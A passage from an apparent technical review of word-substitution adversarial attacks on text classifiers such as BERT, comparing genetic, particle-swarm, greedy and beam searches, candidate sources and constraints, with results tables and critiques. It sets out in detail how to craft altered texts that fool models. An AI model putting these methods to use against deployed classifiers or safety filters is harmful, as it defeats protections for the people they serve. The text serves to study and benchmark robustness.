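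Their faster variant fixes the permitted substitutes before the search begins. For each word of the original text, it takes the 8 nearest neighbours within the distance limit and tests each one with a language model, with the surrounding words unchanged. A candidate passes if

log P(passage with candidate) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5

where the passage includes six words on either side. The attack may replace each word only once, with one of the candidates that passed, so it can never follow a chain of neighbours.

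Fixing the substitutes before the search also saves time, because the language model no longer has to run during it. Jia and colleagues also fixed them because they wanted to train models with guaranteed resistance to every permitted combination, which requires a definite set of combinations. The median IMDB review had 10^31 permitted combinations, and the maximum was 10^271.

The new filter sets a minimum standard for each candidate instead of always keeping the best four, but the standard is low. If the logarithms are natural, a substitute can pass even when it makes the passage about 148 (e^5) times less probable. The filter also doesn't check whether two replacements fit together, because it tests each one separately in the original text.

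Jia and colleagues ran this variant with 60 texts and 40 generations. It lowered the accuracy of a CNN on IMDB from 89% to 7.9%, a success rate of 91%. On SNLI, it lowered the accuracy of a simple model from 83% to 40.5%, a success rate of 51%. Both rates are lower than those of the original attack, as expected with fewer ways to alter a text, but the models were also different.

Some of the altered texts were still poor. In one review, "I thought it was incredible" became "I figured it was unthinkable", and "can't wait till" became "could n't wait unless". Drift was not the cause, because each replacement came from a fixed list for the original word. The attack changed 16 of the review's 60 words (27%), more than the 20% that Alzantot and colleagues had allowed. TextAttack adds the 20% limit to its version of the faster variant.

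TextAttack's version of the 2018 attack also differs from the original in that it does not replace a word that has already been replaced, so the library's results are free of this kind of drift. This version is still slow, and the documentation recommends the faster variant instead.

### GAversary and other later attacks

Later attacks still searched with a population of altered texts but changed what the search optimises or which words it replaces. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, designed a population search for a victim model that returns only a label. Since the search cannot use probabilities, it looks for replacements that keep the altered text as similar as possible to the original.

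Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) introduced GAversary in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. It combines a genetic search with replacements chosen based on context. They contrast it with a 2021 attack by Ye and colleagues, which ranks words by their influence on the model and replaces only the influential ones. GAversary can replace any word except stop words.

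It stores each altered text as a list of positions and replacements, and starts with up to five changes per text. Crossover works much as it did in 2018. It selects parents using a softmax of fitness divided by a temperature of 0.3, which favours the fittest texts less strongly. The three texts in the worked example would have selection chances of 23%, 32% and 45%, instead of 17%, 33% and 50%.

The main change is in the mutation step. As Singh and colleagues describe it, GAversary hides a word, estimates a vector for the gap from the four words on either side, and takes the words nearest to that vector as candidates. It then keeps the candidate that most favours the wrong label. The published examples do not fit this description well. GAversary replaced "mr" with "mister", "unclear" with "nebulous" and "tears" with "crying". These replacements look like neighbours of the original words and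 would be hard to guess from context alone.

Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, an attack that uses gradients to rank words and takes candidate substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings. The table gives after-attack accuracy in per cent, with the percentage of words changed and the average number of queries in brackets.

| Dataset and model | Before | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
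|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, word CNN | 76.8 | 27.6 (12.9; 59) | 44.3 (13.7; 16) | 5.8 (21.4; 92) |
| MR, LSTM | 77.9 | 25.0 (11.8; 57) | 38.6 (11.4; 14) | 7.0 (20.4; 89) |
| MR, BERT | 84.2 | 36.5 (13.7; 63) | 59.8 (12.0; 18) | 19.5 (20.7; 133) |
| AG News, word CNN | 91.6 | 73.9 (6.7; 114) | 82.2 (8.5; 27) | 56.9 (13.1; 204) |
| AG News, LSTM | 91.6 | 73.5 (6.7; 116) | 77.5 (7.6; 25) | 62.1 (12.7; 205) |
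| AG News, BERT | 95.1 | 81.6 (7.3; 123) | 82.9 (7.7; 27) | 73.2 (12.3; 218) |

GAversary lowered accuracy the most in every row. Against BERT, its success rate works out to 77% on MR but only 23% on AG News. It changed nearly twice as many words as the other attacks, and its average USE similarity was slightly lower (0.83 to 0.88, versus 0.85 to 0.93).

Singh and colleagues credit the genetic search for the larger drop in accuracy, but GAversary also has looser constraints than BAE, since it does not check parts of speech or sentence similarity. They did not test the 2018 genetic attack, so their results cannot show whether the new mutation step is an improvement. They did not test TextFooler either. It lowered BERT's accuracy on MR further in Jin and colleagues' experiments than GAversary did in Singh and colleagues', and it changed fewer words, but the two BERT models were trained separately.

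GAversary's reported query counts are hard to reconcile with its settings. Singh and colleagues describe a population of 60 and report no improvement after 20 generations, but they list 20 texts and 30 generations in their settings. Even with the smaller population, a failed attack would need about 600 queries, not counting those used to choose between candidates. GAversary failed on 77% of the AG News items that BERT had classified correctly, yet the reported average is 218 queries. The average may cover only successful attacks, or the program may stop earlier than Singh and colleagues describe.

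Running time depended on the victim model. On a subset of MR, GAversary took 66 seconds against the CNN, compared with 666 for BAE and 117 for A2T. Against BERT, it took 1,547 seconds, about 4% longer than BAE and nearly four times as long as A2T.

Singh and colleagues did not ask readers to judge the altered texts, and some of their examples are doubtful. In a review that mentions "some of the figures from the real-life story", GAversary changed "figures" to "numerals", a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. It also changed "over the screen" to "over per screen", although "the" is a stop word that the attack should have left alone. In a news item about space tourism, it changed "Congress Passes Bill" to "Senate Passes Bill", which keeps the topic but changes the factual claim.

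## The particle-swarm attack: moving many altered texts towards the best ones found

Like the genetic attack, the particle-swarm attack keeps 60 altered texts at once. It keeps each text throughout the search and copies words into it from the best texts found so far, instead of breeding new texts. Zang and colleagues posted the attack in October 2019 and published it at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, in July 2020. They also took their candidate words from a new source, the HowNet dictionary, so either the new search or the new candidates could explain the attack's high success rates.

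### Candidates from HowNet

The HowNet dictionary describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. It lists the sememes of each sense of a word separately. The attack may swap two words if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. It replaces only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and the new word must have the same part of speech and grammatical form, so a plural noun can replace only another plural noun.

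*Textual Adversarial Attack as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Yang and colleagues, 2019), an early draft of the paper, gives two reasons for using sememes. Related words such as "car" and "road" may be close together in an embedding but have different sememes, and HowNet, unlike WordNet, covers names.

HowNet supplies far more candidates per word than the two sources used in the genetic attack and PWWS:

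| Source of candidates | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings, filtered by a language model | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| WordNet | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| HowNet | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 |

The first row is low because the genetic attack is designed to keep at most four candidates per word. TextFooler takes up to 50 from the same kind of embeddings. The difference between WordNet and HowNet is real, however, and greatly affects the size of the search space. If every word in a 20-word sentence has 11 candidates instead of 3, the number of possible texts grows from 4^20 to 12^20, a factor of about 3.5 billion.

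Not all of these candidates are synonyms. In an example from Zang and colleagues, "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped", the word "pie" has no WordNet synonym. The embeddings yield "tart", "pizza", "apple", "cake" and "shoemaker", the last probably because a cobbler is both a fruit pie and a person who mends shoes. HowNet yields more than 60 words, including "pizza", "cheese", "ham", "popcorn" and "chocolate".

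None of these HowNet candidates is a synonym in the ordinary sense. Some Americans call a pizza a pie, but cheese is a different food. Under the attack's rule, "pie" and "cheese" must have the same sememes in HowNet in at least one sense, so HowNet's description is too coarse to distinguish them. Zang and colleagues call many of the candidates appropriate, which is true if the word only has to fit the sentence. The early draft also lists "rice", "tofu" and "chocolate" as substitutes for "roast-duck" in a restaurant review.

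Whether this matters depends on the task. A film review stays negative if a character breaks a cheese dish instead of a pie dish, but in entailment classification, changing "a man is eating a pie" to "a man is eating cheese" can easily change the correct label.

The rule also shares PWWS's weakness with words that have several meanings. It allows a substitution when one sense matches, even if the sentence uses the word in another sense.

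### How the swarm searches

James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced particle-swarm optimisation in 1995, inspired by flocks of birds looking for food. A particle is one possible solution, described by a list of numbers that give its position. Each particle remembers the best position it has visited, its individual best, and all of them know the best position that any particle has visited, the global best. In each round, a particle's velocity changes according to

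velocity = w × velocity + c₁r₁ × (individual best − position) + c₂r₂ × (global best − position)

and the particle then adds the velocity to its position. The inertia weight w determines how much of the old velocity it keeps, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. If a particle is at 2, its individual best at 5 and the global best at 9, both pulls are upwards.

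Each particle is a text, and each dimension is the word at one position. Subtracting "film" from "movie" has no meaning, so Zang and colleagues give each word its own velocity, which sets the chance that the text copies a word from one of the best texts.

The search takes these steps:

1. Make 60 copies of the original text, each with one randomly chosen word replaced, and give their words random velocities.
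2. Submit the texts to the victim model. The score is the probability of the target label. Update the individual bests and the global best, and stop if the model gives a text the target label.
3. Update the velocity of every word.
4. Decide at random whether each text moves towards its individual best. If it does, it copies each word from that best with the chance set by the word's velocity. Then do the same with the global best.
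5. Mutate some of the texts by replacing one more word, and return to step 2.

The attack fails if no altered text changes the classifier's prediction within 20 rounds. The candidates for each position are always substitutes for the original word, so the attack cannot move from "good" to "poor" through a chain of replacements, as the original genetic attack can.

Two settings change as the search proceeds. The chance of moving towards the individual best starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.2, while the chance of moving towards the global best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. This lets the texts explore different combinations at first and gather around the best one later. The inertia weight also falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2:

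ω = (0.8 − 0.2) × (T − t)/T + 0.2

where t is the current round and T the maximum number of rounds. Halfway through, ω is 0.5.

Mutation introduces words that none of the best texts contain. Its probability is

max(0, 1 − kE/D)

where E is the number of changed words, D is the length of the text, and k is a positive constant. With k = 2, a 20-word text with four changed words has a 60% chance of another mutation, and one with ten has none. The limit applies only to mutation, since a text can still pick up more changes by copying from the bests.

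### The sign in the velocity formula

The printed formula for updating a word's velocity V is

V = ωV + (1 − ω) × [I(individual best, text) + I(global best, text)]

where I is 1 if the two texts have the same word at that position and −1 if they have different words. The chance of copying is then 1 / (1 + e^(−V)).

The sign of I appears to be reversed. Suppose the inertia weight is 0.8, a word's velocity is 0.5, and the word differs from the one in the same position in both best texts.

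| | Printed formula | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two comparisons | −2 | 2 |
| New velocity | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.0 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 |
| Chance of copying | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The printed formula makes copying a word from the best texts less likely where the words differ. Copying is most likely where the words already match, so it changes nothing there.

The problem gets worse as the inertia weight falls. At a weight of 0.2, the same word would have a velocity of −1.5 and a copying chance of 18% under the printed formula, compared with 1.7 and 85% with the sign reversed. Both velocities are within the early draft's limits of −3 and 3. According to the draft, the texts should gather at the best positions in the later rounds, which fits only the reversed sign.

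TextAttack's code for the search does use the reversed sign, with values of 3 for different words and −3 for matching ones, but a second reversal cancels the first. The routine that moves a text takes two texts, copies the first, and replaces words in the copy with words from the second according to the velocities. TextAttack passes the best text first and the moving text second, so a high velocity makes the moving text more likely to keep its own word.

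In the example above, TextAttack's values raise the velocity to 0.4 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.6. The moving text then has an 83% chance of keeping its own word and a 17% chance of taking the best text's word. The library therefore behaves like the printed formula, with an even stronger bias against copying. A GitHub user has asked whether the order of the two texts is right. A comment in the code describes the step as a move towards the best text, so the order is probably a mistake, and the library's results may understate how well swarm search works.

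TextAttack's version of the whole attack also omits the 25% limit on changed words that Zang and colleagues imposed.

### Results

Zang and colleagues attacked BERT and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads a text in both directions. From each dataset they took 1,000 texts of 10 to 100 words that the model had classified correctly, so the IMDB reviews were much shorter than average. The SNLI hypotheses must have been longer than the usual eight words, because an attack has to change at least one word and the attacks changed less than an eighth of the words on average.

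The full attack succeeded against BERT on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, 91.2% of SST-2 sentences and 78.9% of SNLI pairs. Its success rates against the BiLSTM were 100%, 93.8% and 73.4%. The next table compares the quality of the texts that fooled BERT in this attack, the genetic attack and PWWS. The grammar column gives the percentage increase in errors found by an automatic grammar checker.

| Dataset | Attack | Words changed (%) | Increase in grammar errors (%) | Perplexity |
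|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Genetic | 7.41 | 4.22 | 106.1 |
| | PWWS | 4.49 | 4.48 | 98.6 |
| | Particle swarm | 3.69 | 1.57 | 90.7 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 10.41 | 5.09 | 314.2 |
| | PWWS | 8.51 | 4.11 | 316.3 |
| | Particle swarm | 8.24 | 2.03 | 289.9 |
| SNLI | Genetic | 13.04 | 15.09 | 225.9 |
| | PWWS | 11.60 | 11.65 | 285.0 |
| | Particle swarm | 11.72 | 10.14 | 223.2 |

The particle-swarm attack did best on every measure except the share of words changed on SNLI, where PWWS was slightly ahead. Its lead in grammar is clearest on the two sentiment datasets. Much of that lead probably comes from the rule that a substitute must have the same grammatical form as the word it replaces. The averages cover only successful attacks, and the particle-swarm attack succeeded more often, so its averages probably include more texts that are hard to attack. This makes its lead more impressive.

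The published examples vary in quality. In one review, the attack changed "best" to "bestest" and "Full of dread" to "Ample of dread", which is poor English but still praise. In an SST-2 sentence, it made the prediction negative by changing "happy" to "jovial". It also changed "one of the worst films of it's genre" to "one of the seediest", which is less clearly a judgement of the film's quality. The genetic attack did worse on the same review by changing "worst" to "biggest".

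### Separating the candidates from the search

Zang and colleagues also combined each source of candidates with each search method, with these success rates against BERT, in per cent. "Greedy" is the PWWS search.

| Candidates | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Genetic | 87.5 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
| Embeddings | Greedy | 62.5 | 56.2 | 42.4 |
| WordNet | Genetic | 92.9 | 78.4 | 56.0 |
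| WordNet | Greedy | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 |
| WordNet | Particle swarm | 96.2 | 80.9 | 62.6 |
| HowNet | Greedy | 80.5 | 74.8 | 66.3 |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 98.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |

This comparison omits two combinations, embeddings with swarm search and HowNet with genetic search, because the paper reports identical success rates for them on both models and all three datasets. The altered texts they produce differ in words changed, grammar and perplexity, so one row of success rates is almost certainly a copy of the other.

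With swarm search, using HowNet's candidate words instead of WordNet's raised the attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points on IMDB, 10.3 on SST-2 and 16.3 on SNLI. The gain is small on IMDB because the attack already succeeded on 96% of the reviews with WordNet. SNLI's short hypotheses have few words to replace, so extra candidates for each word help more.

With HowNet's candidates, replacing greedy search with swarm search raised the attack success rate by 18.2 points on IMDB, 16.4 on SST-2 and 12.6 on SNLI. Much of this gain comes from keeping a population and making more queries rather than from the swarm's particular rules. Genetic search also keeps a population, and with WordNet's candidates, swarm search beat it by only 3.3, 2.5 and 6.6 points on the same datasets.

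The early draft includes the missing comparison for a BiLSTM on short film-review sentences. With HowNet's candidates, genetic search succeeded 92.6% of the time and swarm search 94.6%. Switching genetic search from WordNet's candidates to HowNet's raised its success rate much more, from 73.8% to 92.6%. The draft used an earlier version of the swarm search, so these figures don't exactly fill the gap in the table, but they also suggest that the candidates matter more than the choice between the two searches.

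The texts are also better mainly because of the candidates. Greedy search with HowNet's candidates changed 8.14% of the words on SST-2 and 10.09% on SNLI, less than swarm search, and its texts had lower perplexity on both datasets. With WordNet's candidates, greedy search changed slightly fewer words than swarm search and produced more fluent texts. However, greedy search succeeded on fewer texts, and those may have been easier to attack.

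Zang and colleagues report that swarm search also beat genetic search across different population sizes and numbers of rounds, especially when both were small. They present this as evidence of efficiency, but the number of queries per round can vary. TextAttack's swarm search tries every candidate at every position before mutating a text, which takes up to 220 queries for a 20-word text with 11 candidates per word. The genetic attack uses four queries per mutation. If the original program works the same way, swarm search has a large advantage when both attacks run for the same number of rounds.

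A later particle-swarm attack, *LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), draws the starting velocities from a distribution that occasionally produces very large values, so that the texts explore more widely. It also adjusts the inertia weight to each text's score and makes the single best replacement available at each mutation. Across three victim models and three datasets, LEAP succeeded 79.1% of the time on average, compared with 73.0% for the attack by Zang and colleagues.

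LEAP takes its candidates from WordNet. Zang and colleagues counted three to four times as many candidates per word in HowNet, which contradicts Xiao and colleagues' argument that HowNet gives too small a search space. LEAP's search also doesn't seem to be much better than the standard swarm search. In August 2026, TextAttack's developers gave both searches the same WordNet candidates and the same limits, and attacked a CNN trained on AG News. Both succeeded on 95% of 20 news items, with averages of 44,072 queries for LEAP and 46,753 for the standard search. With a limit of 2,000 queries, LEAP succeeded on 24% of 100 items and the standard search on 23%. These samples are too small to rule out a modest difference.

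### The human study

Zang and colleagues hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge 200 altered SST-2 sentences for each combination of attack and victim model. Three workers labelled each sentence as positive or negative, and the majority decided the label. They also rated its naturalness as 1 (machine generated), 2 (not sure) or 3 (written by a person). Validity is the share of altered sentences that kept the original's label.

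| Texts | Validity, BiLSTM (%) | Validity, BERT (%) | Naturalness, BiLSTM | Naturalness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 65.5 | 74.5 | 2.205 | 2.165 |
| PWWS | 72.0 | 66.5 | 2.190 | 2.165 |
| Particle swarm | 70.5 | 72.0 | 2.210 | 2.180 |

The unaltered sentences scored 90.0% for validity and 2.30 for naturalness. All three attacks therefore changed how readers understood a substantial share of the sentences. Validity did not differ significantly between the particle-swarm attack and the other two. But with 200 sentences per group, the margin of error on a difference is about nine points, so the study could not have detected a moderate advantage.

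The naturalness scores are even less informative, because the workers were evidently unsure about many sentences that people had written. The original sentences averaged only 2.30 out of 3, and the altered ones did not score significantly lower.

In a further test, Zang and colleagues loosened the genetic attack's limits to let it consider more neighbours of each word, more distant neighbours, and up to ten candidates after the language-model filter. The last column below gives a better comparison by multiplying the success rate by validity, to estimate the share of attacks on BERT that both fooled the model and kept the label.

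| Attack on SST-2 | Success (%) | Validity (%) | Successful and valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 66.2 | 74.5 | 49 |
| Genetic, looser limits | 83.5 | 56.5 | 47 |
| PWWS | 64.6 | 66.5 | 43 |
| Particle swarm | 91.2 | 72.0 | 66 |

Looser limits raised the genetic attack's success rate by 17 points but did not increase the number of valid examples. The particle-swarm attack produced many more valid examples, although its validity was no better than the original genetic attack's. This is the strongest evidence for HowNet's candidates, since they gave the attack more ways to fool the model without the loss of validity that came with using more distant neighbours in the embeddings. The particle-swarm attack's altered texts also transferred somewhat better to other models overall and were more useful for defensive training.

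That evidence covers only sentiment, the task in which changing "pie" to "cheese" is least likely to make the original label wrong. HowNet's candidates brought their largest gain against BERT on SNLI, where the same change could make the label wrong. Zang and colleagues did not have anyone check the labels of the altered SNLI pairs.

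## The attacks compared with the same candidates and constraints

The five attacks differ in how they choose words, where they find candidates and which altered texts they accept. The table lists these choices, using TextAttack's values where a paper gives no number or the released program differs from the paper.

| Attack | Measure of a word's importance | Source of candidates | Constraints | Search method |
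|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | None; random choice, weighted by number of neighbours | 8 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | Word cosine of about 0.75, language-model score, at most 20–25% of words changed | Genetic algorithm |
| PWWS | Effect of the best synonym, weighted by saliency | WordNet, plus named entities | None | Greedy, in ranked order |
| TextFooler | Drop in probability after deleting the word | 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | Word cosine of 0.5, part of speech, sentence cosine of 0.88 | Greedy, in ranked order |
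| BERT-Attack | Drop in logit after hiding the word | BERT's 48 best predictions | Sentence cosine of 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | Greedy, in ranked order |
| Particle swarm | None | HowNet words with the same sememes | Part of speech and grammatical form, at most 25% of words changed | Particle swarm |

A high published success rate can come from the choice made in any of these columns. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat the genetic attack, but Yoo and colleagues point out that TextFooler filtered its texts with a sentence encoder, while the genetic attack used a language model. Yoo and colleagues also criticise a 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues for claiming a better search method than the genetic attack's while setting no limit on changes of meaning. Ren and colleagues compared search methods on the same candidates, as did Zang and colleagues, but each group tested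 only a few of the published methods.

### Greedy and genetic search under the same constraints

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic algorithm against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences. They ran both first with TextFooler's constraints, then with the strict constraints of TFAdjusted, whose thresholds they had chosen based on human ratings.

| Constraints | Search | Success (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries |
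|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1 | 18.9 | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0 | 17.2 | 3,226 |
| Strict | Greedy | 10.6 | 11.1 | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0 | 11.0 | 4,432 |

The genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often under both sets of constraints, the reverse of what Jin and colleagues reported. TextFooler's lead there must therefore have come from its looser constraints. Tightening the constraints lowered each search's success rate by more than 80 points, about twenty times the largest difference between the two searches.

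Re-implementing an attack can change its success rate more than changing its search algorithm does. TextFooler's original results on MR correspond to a success rate of 86.6%, 4.5 points lower than in this test.

Under strict constraints, greedy search also needed fewer queries because it had fewer candidates to try. The genetic algorithm needed more, probably because most of its attacks failed and so ran for all their generations.

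### Ten search methods in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues extended this kind of test to ten search methods. They attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR, using 500 texts from MR and 1,000 from each of the other datasets. Every method searched the same three spaces:

- **Embeddings:** neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings with a cosine of at least 0.9, in a text with a BERTScore of at least 0.9;
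- **HowNet:** words with matching sememes, in a text with a BERTScore of at least 0.9;
- **WordNet:** synonyms, in a text with a USE angular similarity of at least 0.9.

BERTScore compares two texts by matching the vector BERT computes for each word in context with the most similar vector in the other text. In all three spaces, a replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original word, and no attack could replace a stop word or replace the same word twice.

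Plain greedy search does not rank the words. In each round it tries every candidate at every position and makes the single best change.

Beam search extends plain greedy search by keeping several altered texts instead of one. In each round it tries every possible one-word change to each of them, then keeps the b texts that most lower the probability of the true label, where b is the beam width. With b = 1, this is plain greedy search.

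The extra texts help when the best first change does not lead to a successful attack. Suppose one replacement lowers the probability of the true label from 0.90 to 0.70 and another lowers it only to 0.75. Greedy search keeps only the 0.70 text. If a second change can bring the 0.75 text to 0.45 but none can bring the 0.70 text below 0.55, greedy search misses the two-word solution, while a beam of width 2 keeps both texts and finds it.

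The number of queries each search needs grows differently with the length of the text. In the table, W is the number of words, T the number of candidates per word, p the population size and g the number of rounds. The query counts are for BERT with embedding candidates.

| Search | Maximum queries grow with | MR | Yelp | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking | W × T | 29 | 189 | 6.5 times |
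| Plain greedy | W² × T | 35 | 810 | 23 times |
| Beam, width 8 | b × W² × T | 175 | 5,546 | 32 times |
| Genetic | g × p × T | 516 | 5,098 | 10 times |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 2,413 | 20,279 | 8 times |

Ranked search visits each word once, so doubling a text's length roughly doubles the queries. Plain greedy search tries up to W × T changes per round for up to W rounds, so doubling the length can quadruple them. Yelp reviews are on average 7.6 times as long as MR sentences, according to Jin and colleagues. Plain greedy search's query count rose by less than the square of that ratio, presumably because successful attacks stop long before they have replaced every word. The genetic algorithm's maximum query count does not depend on length, but its average still rose tenfold, so its successful attacks on reviews must have taken more generations.

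The next table gives percentage success rates against BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries in brackets. The "unknown" ranking uses saliency alone, and the gradient ranking needs access to the model's internals.

| Search | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9 (61) | 72.3 (279) | 53.9 (118) |
| Gradient ranking | 33.2 (55) | 77.6 (189) | 53.7 (94) |
| Unknown ranking | 33.2 (187) | 92.3 (344) | 55.3 (232) |
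| Deletion ranking | 33.7 (189) | 91.9 (364) | 54.3 (238) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3 (259) | 95.1 (1,300) | 58.2 (395) |
| Genetic | 37.6 (5,098) | 89.3 (11,015) | 62.1 (8,257) |
| Plain greedy | 39.5 (810) | 93.2 (3,668) | 63.2 (1,480) |
| Beam, width 4 | 42.0 (2,857) | 95.0 (10,766) | 65.9 (5,033) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7 (5,546) | 95.6 (19,810) | 67.3 (9,674) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2 (20,279) | 96.6 (62,346) | 74.9 (28,971) |

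The choice of candidate words affected the success rate far more than the search method did. With embedding candidates, switching from deletion ranking to swarm search raised the success rate by 13.5 points and took 107 times as many queries. Keeping deletion ranking but switching to HowNet's candidates raised it by 58 points and took about twice as many queries.

Some of that 58-point gain comes from looser constraints, because only substitutes from the embedding space have to meet a minimum word similarity. Yoo and colleagues could not apply a minimum to HowNet, since its words may have no embedding vector, and they assumed that a curated source would supply only similar words. But HowNet lists "cheese" as a substitute for "pie", which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

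The other models and datasets gave these success rates, in per cent:

| Model, dataset | Candidates | Random | Deletion | PWWS | Plain greedy | Genetic | Beam, width 8 | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | Embeddings | 17.6 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| | HowNet | 48.8 | 53.6 | 73.6 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| | WordNet | 53.4 | 54.0 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
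| BERT, SNLI | Embeddings | 18.3 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| | HowNet | 82.6 | 84.8 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| | WordNet | 46.2 | 46.7 | 49.1 | 49.6 | 52.2 | 52.6 | 51.9 |
| LSTM, Yelp | Embeddings | 47.4 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 53.5 | 54.9 |
| | HowNet | 88.3 | 95.2 | 97.3 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| | WordNet | 74.6 | 75.3 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 82.3 | 84.4 |
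| LSTM, MR | Embeddings | 34.4 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 38.6 | 39.0 |
| | HowNet | 68.0 | 80.2 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| | WordNet | 71.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.6 |

Swarm search beat the wider beam by an average of 1.2 points over all fifteen combinations, but almost all of that lead came from Yelp. On the short texts of MR and SNLI, the average lead was 0.1 points. These figures may understate how well swarm search performs, because Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack, whose 2020 version may already have contained the apparent error in how it moves particles.

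The genetic algorithm did worst for the number of queries it used. It used more queries than the wider beam in 11 of the 15 combinations and succeeded more often in only one.

Yoo and colleagues are also sceptical of the PWWS ranking. It used more queries than plain greedy search in 8 combinations, all involving short texts, and its success rate was about 1.5 points lower on average. But on Yelp with HowNet candidates, PWWS used about a third as many queries as plain greedy search and fooled BERT slightly more often, so it is a reasonable compromise for long texts.

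Yoo and colleagues compared the quality of the altered texts using only the original texts on which every search succeeded, so all the averages cover the same ones. The figures are for BERT on Yelp with embedding candidates.

| Search | Words changed (%) | Increase in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.18 | 59.1 |
| Deletion ranking | 6.85 | 47.2 |
| Particle swarm | 6.61 | 47.3 |
| Genetic | 5.06 | 33.9 |
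| PWWS ranking | 4.36 | 27.3 |
| Plain greedy | 3.41 | 21.5 |
| Beam, width 8 | 3.20 | 20.1 |

Swarm search changed twice as many words as beam search on the same reviews. Its higher success rate on Yelp therefore comes with lower-quality text as well as more queries.

Yoo and colleagues also measured success under query limits of up to 20,000 per text for Yelp and 3,000 for MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the ranked searches did best under low limits, but plain greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose. The genetic and swarm searches did worse. Under the lowest limits, random order beat deletion ranking, which uses one query per word before replacing anything. On SNLI, deletion ranking never made up for these extra queries. With embedding candidates, it needed 22 queries, while plain greedy search needed 7.

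They advise using beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for longer ones. For the highest success rate on long texts, regardless of the number of queries, they recommend beam or swarm search.

### Why random order works in one test and fails in another

On Yelp, with candidates drawn from word embeddings, attacking words in random order succeeded 29.9% of the time, almost as often as ranking them by deletion (33.7%). But when Jin and colleagues removed the ranking from TextFooler, its success rate on MR fell from 87% to 21%.

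The difference arises because Jin and colleagues kept a cap on changed words in that test, while Yoo and colleagues set none. Without a cap, an attack that changed words in random order eventually reached the influential ones, but it changed more of the other words before that.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, found the same trade-off when they attacked BERT with WordNet candidates and no cap on changed words. Their own attack ranks words by the product of two scores. One comes from a separate model's attention weights, which indicate the words that model relied on, and the other estimates the effect of each word's synonyms. To save queries, the attack groups altered texts with similar sentence vectors and submits only one from each group.

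| Dataset | Success, random order (%) | Success, ranked (%) | Words changed, random order (%) | Words changed, ranked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.5 | 96.4 | 13.3 | 7.5 |
| Yelp | 87.3 | 92.6 | 15.0 | 9.8 |
| MultiNLI | 88.8 | 95.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 |

Attacking words in random order changes about 29 words in an average IMDB review, while following the ranking changes about 16. The ranking therefore reduces the number of changes more than it raises the success rate.

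A limit on overall similarity can work much like a cap on changed words. This probably explains why order mattered so much with HowNet candidates in Yoo and colleagues' tests, where random order reached 72.3% on Yelp and deletion ranking 91.9%. HowNet's words are often further in meaning from the originals, so each replacement lowers the BERTScore more and the attack can make fewer replacements before reaching the limit. The limit would also explain PWWS's 20-point lead over deletion ranking on MR, because PWWS measures the effect of each word's best replacement beforehand and so wastes fewer changes.

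Maheshwary and colleagues also compared their attack with earlier ones, each time taking candidate words from the same source as the earlier attack. Against BERT on IMDB, particle-swarm search succeeded 99.0% of the time with 81,351 queries, while their ranked search succeeded 97.4% of the time with 737 queries.

### Choosing the replacements at random too

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, tested even simpler attacks on BERT. Their random attack visits the words in random order, tries one randomly chosen neighbour for each, and keeps it if it helps. Two variants try the closest or the farthest permitted neighbour instead. A stronger version of the random attack goes through the text repeatedly and, unlike the other searches, can replace the same word more than once.

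The strict setting required a word cosine similarity and a BERTScore of at least 0.9, and the lax setting lowered both thresholds to 0.7. Both settings also required the replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word. The last setting had no constraints, so any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours could replace it. The table gives success rates on MR in per cent, with the number of queries in brackets.

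| Search | Strict | Lax | No constraints |
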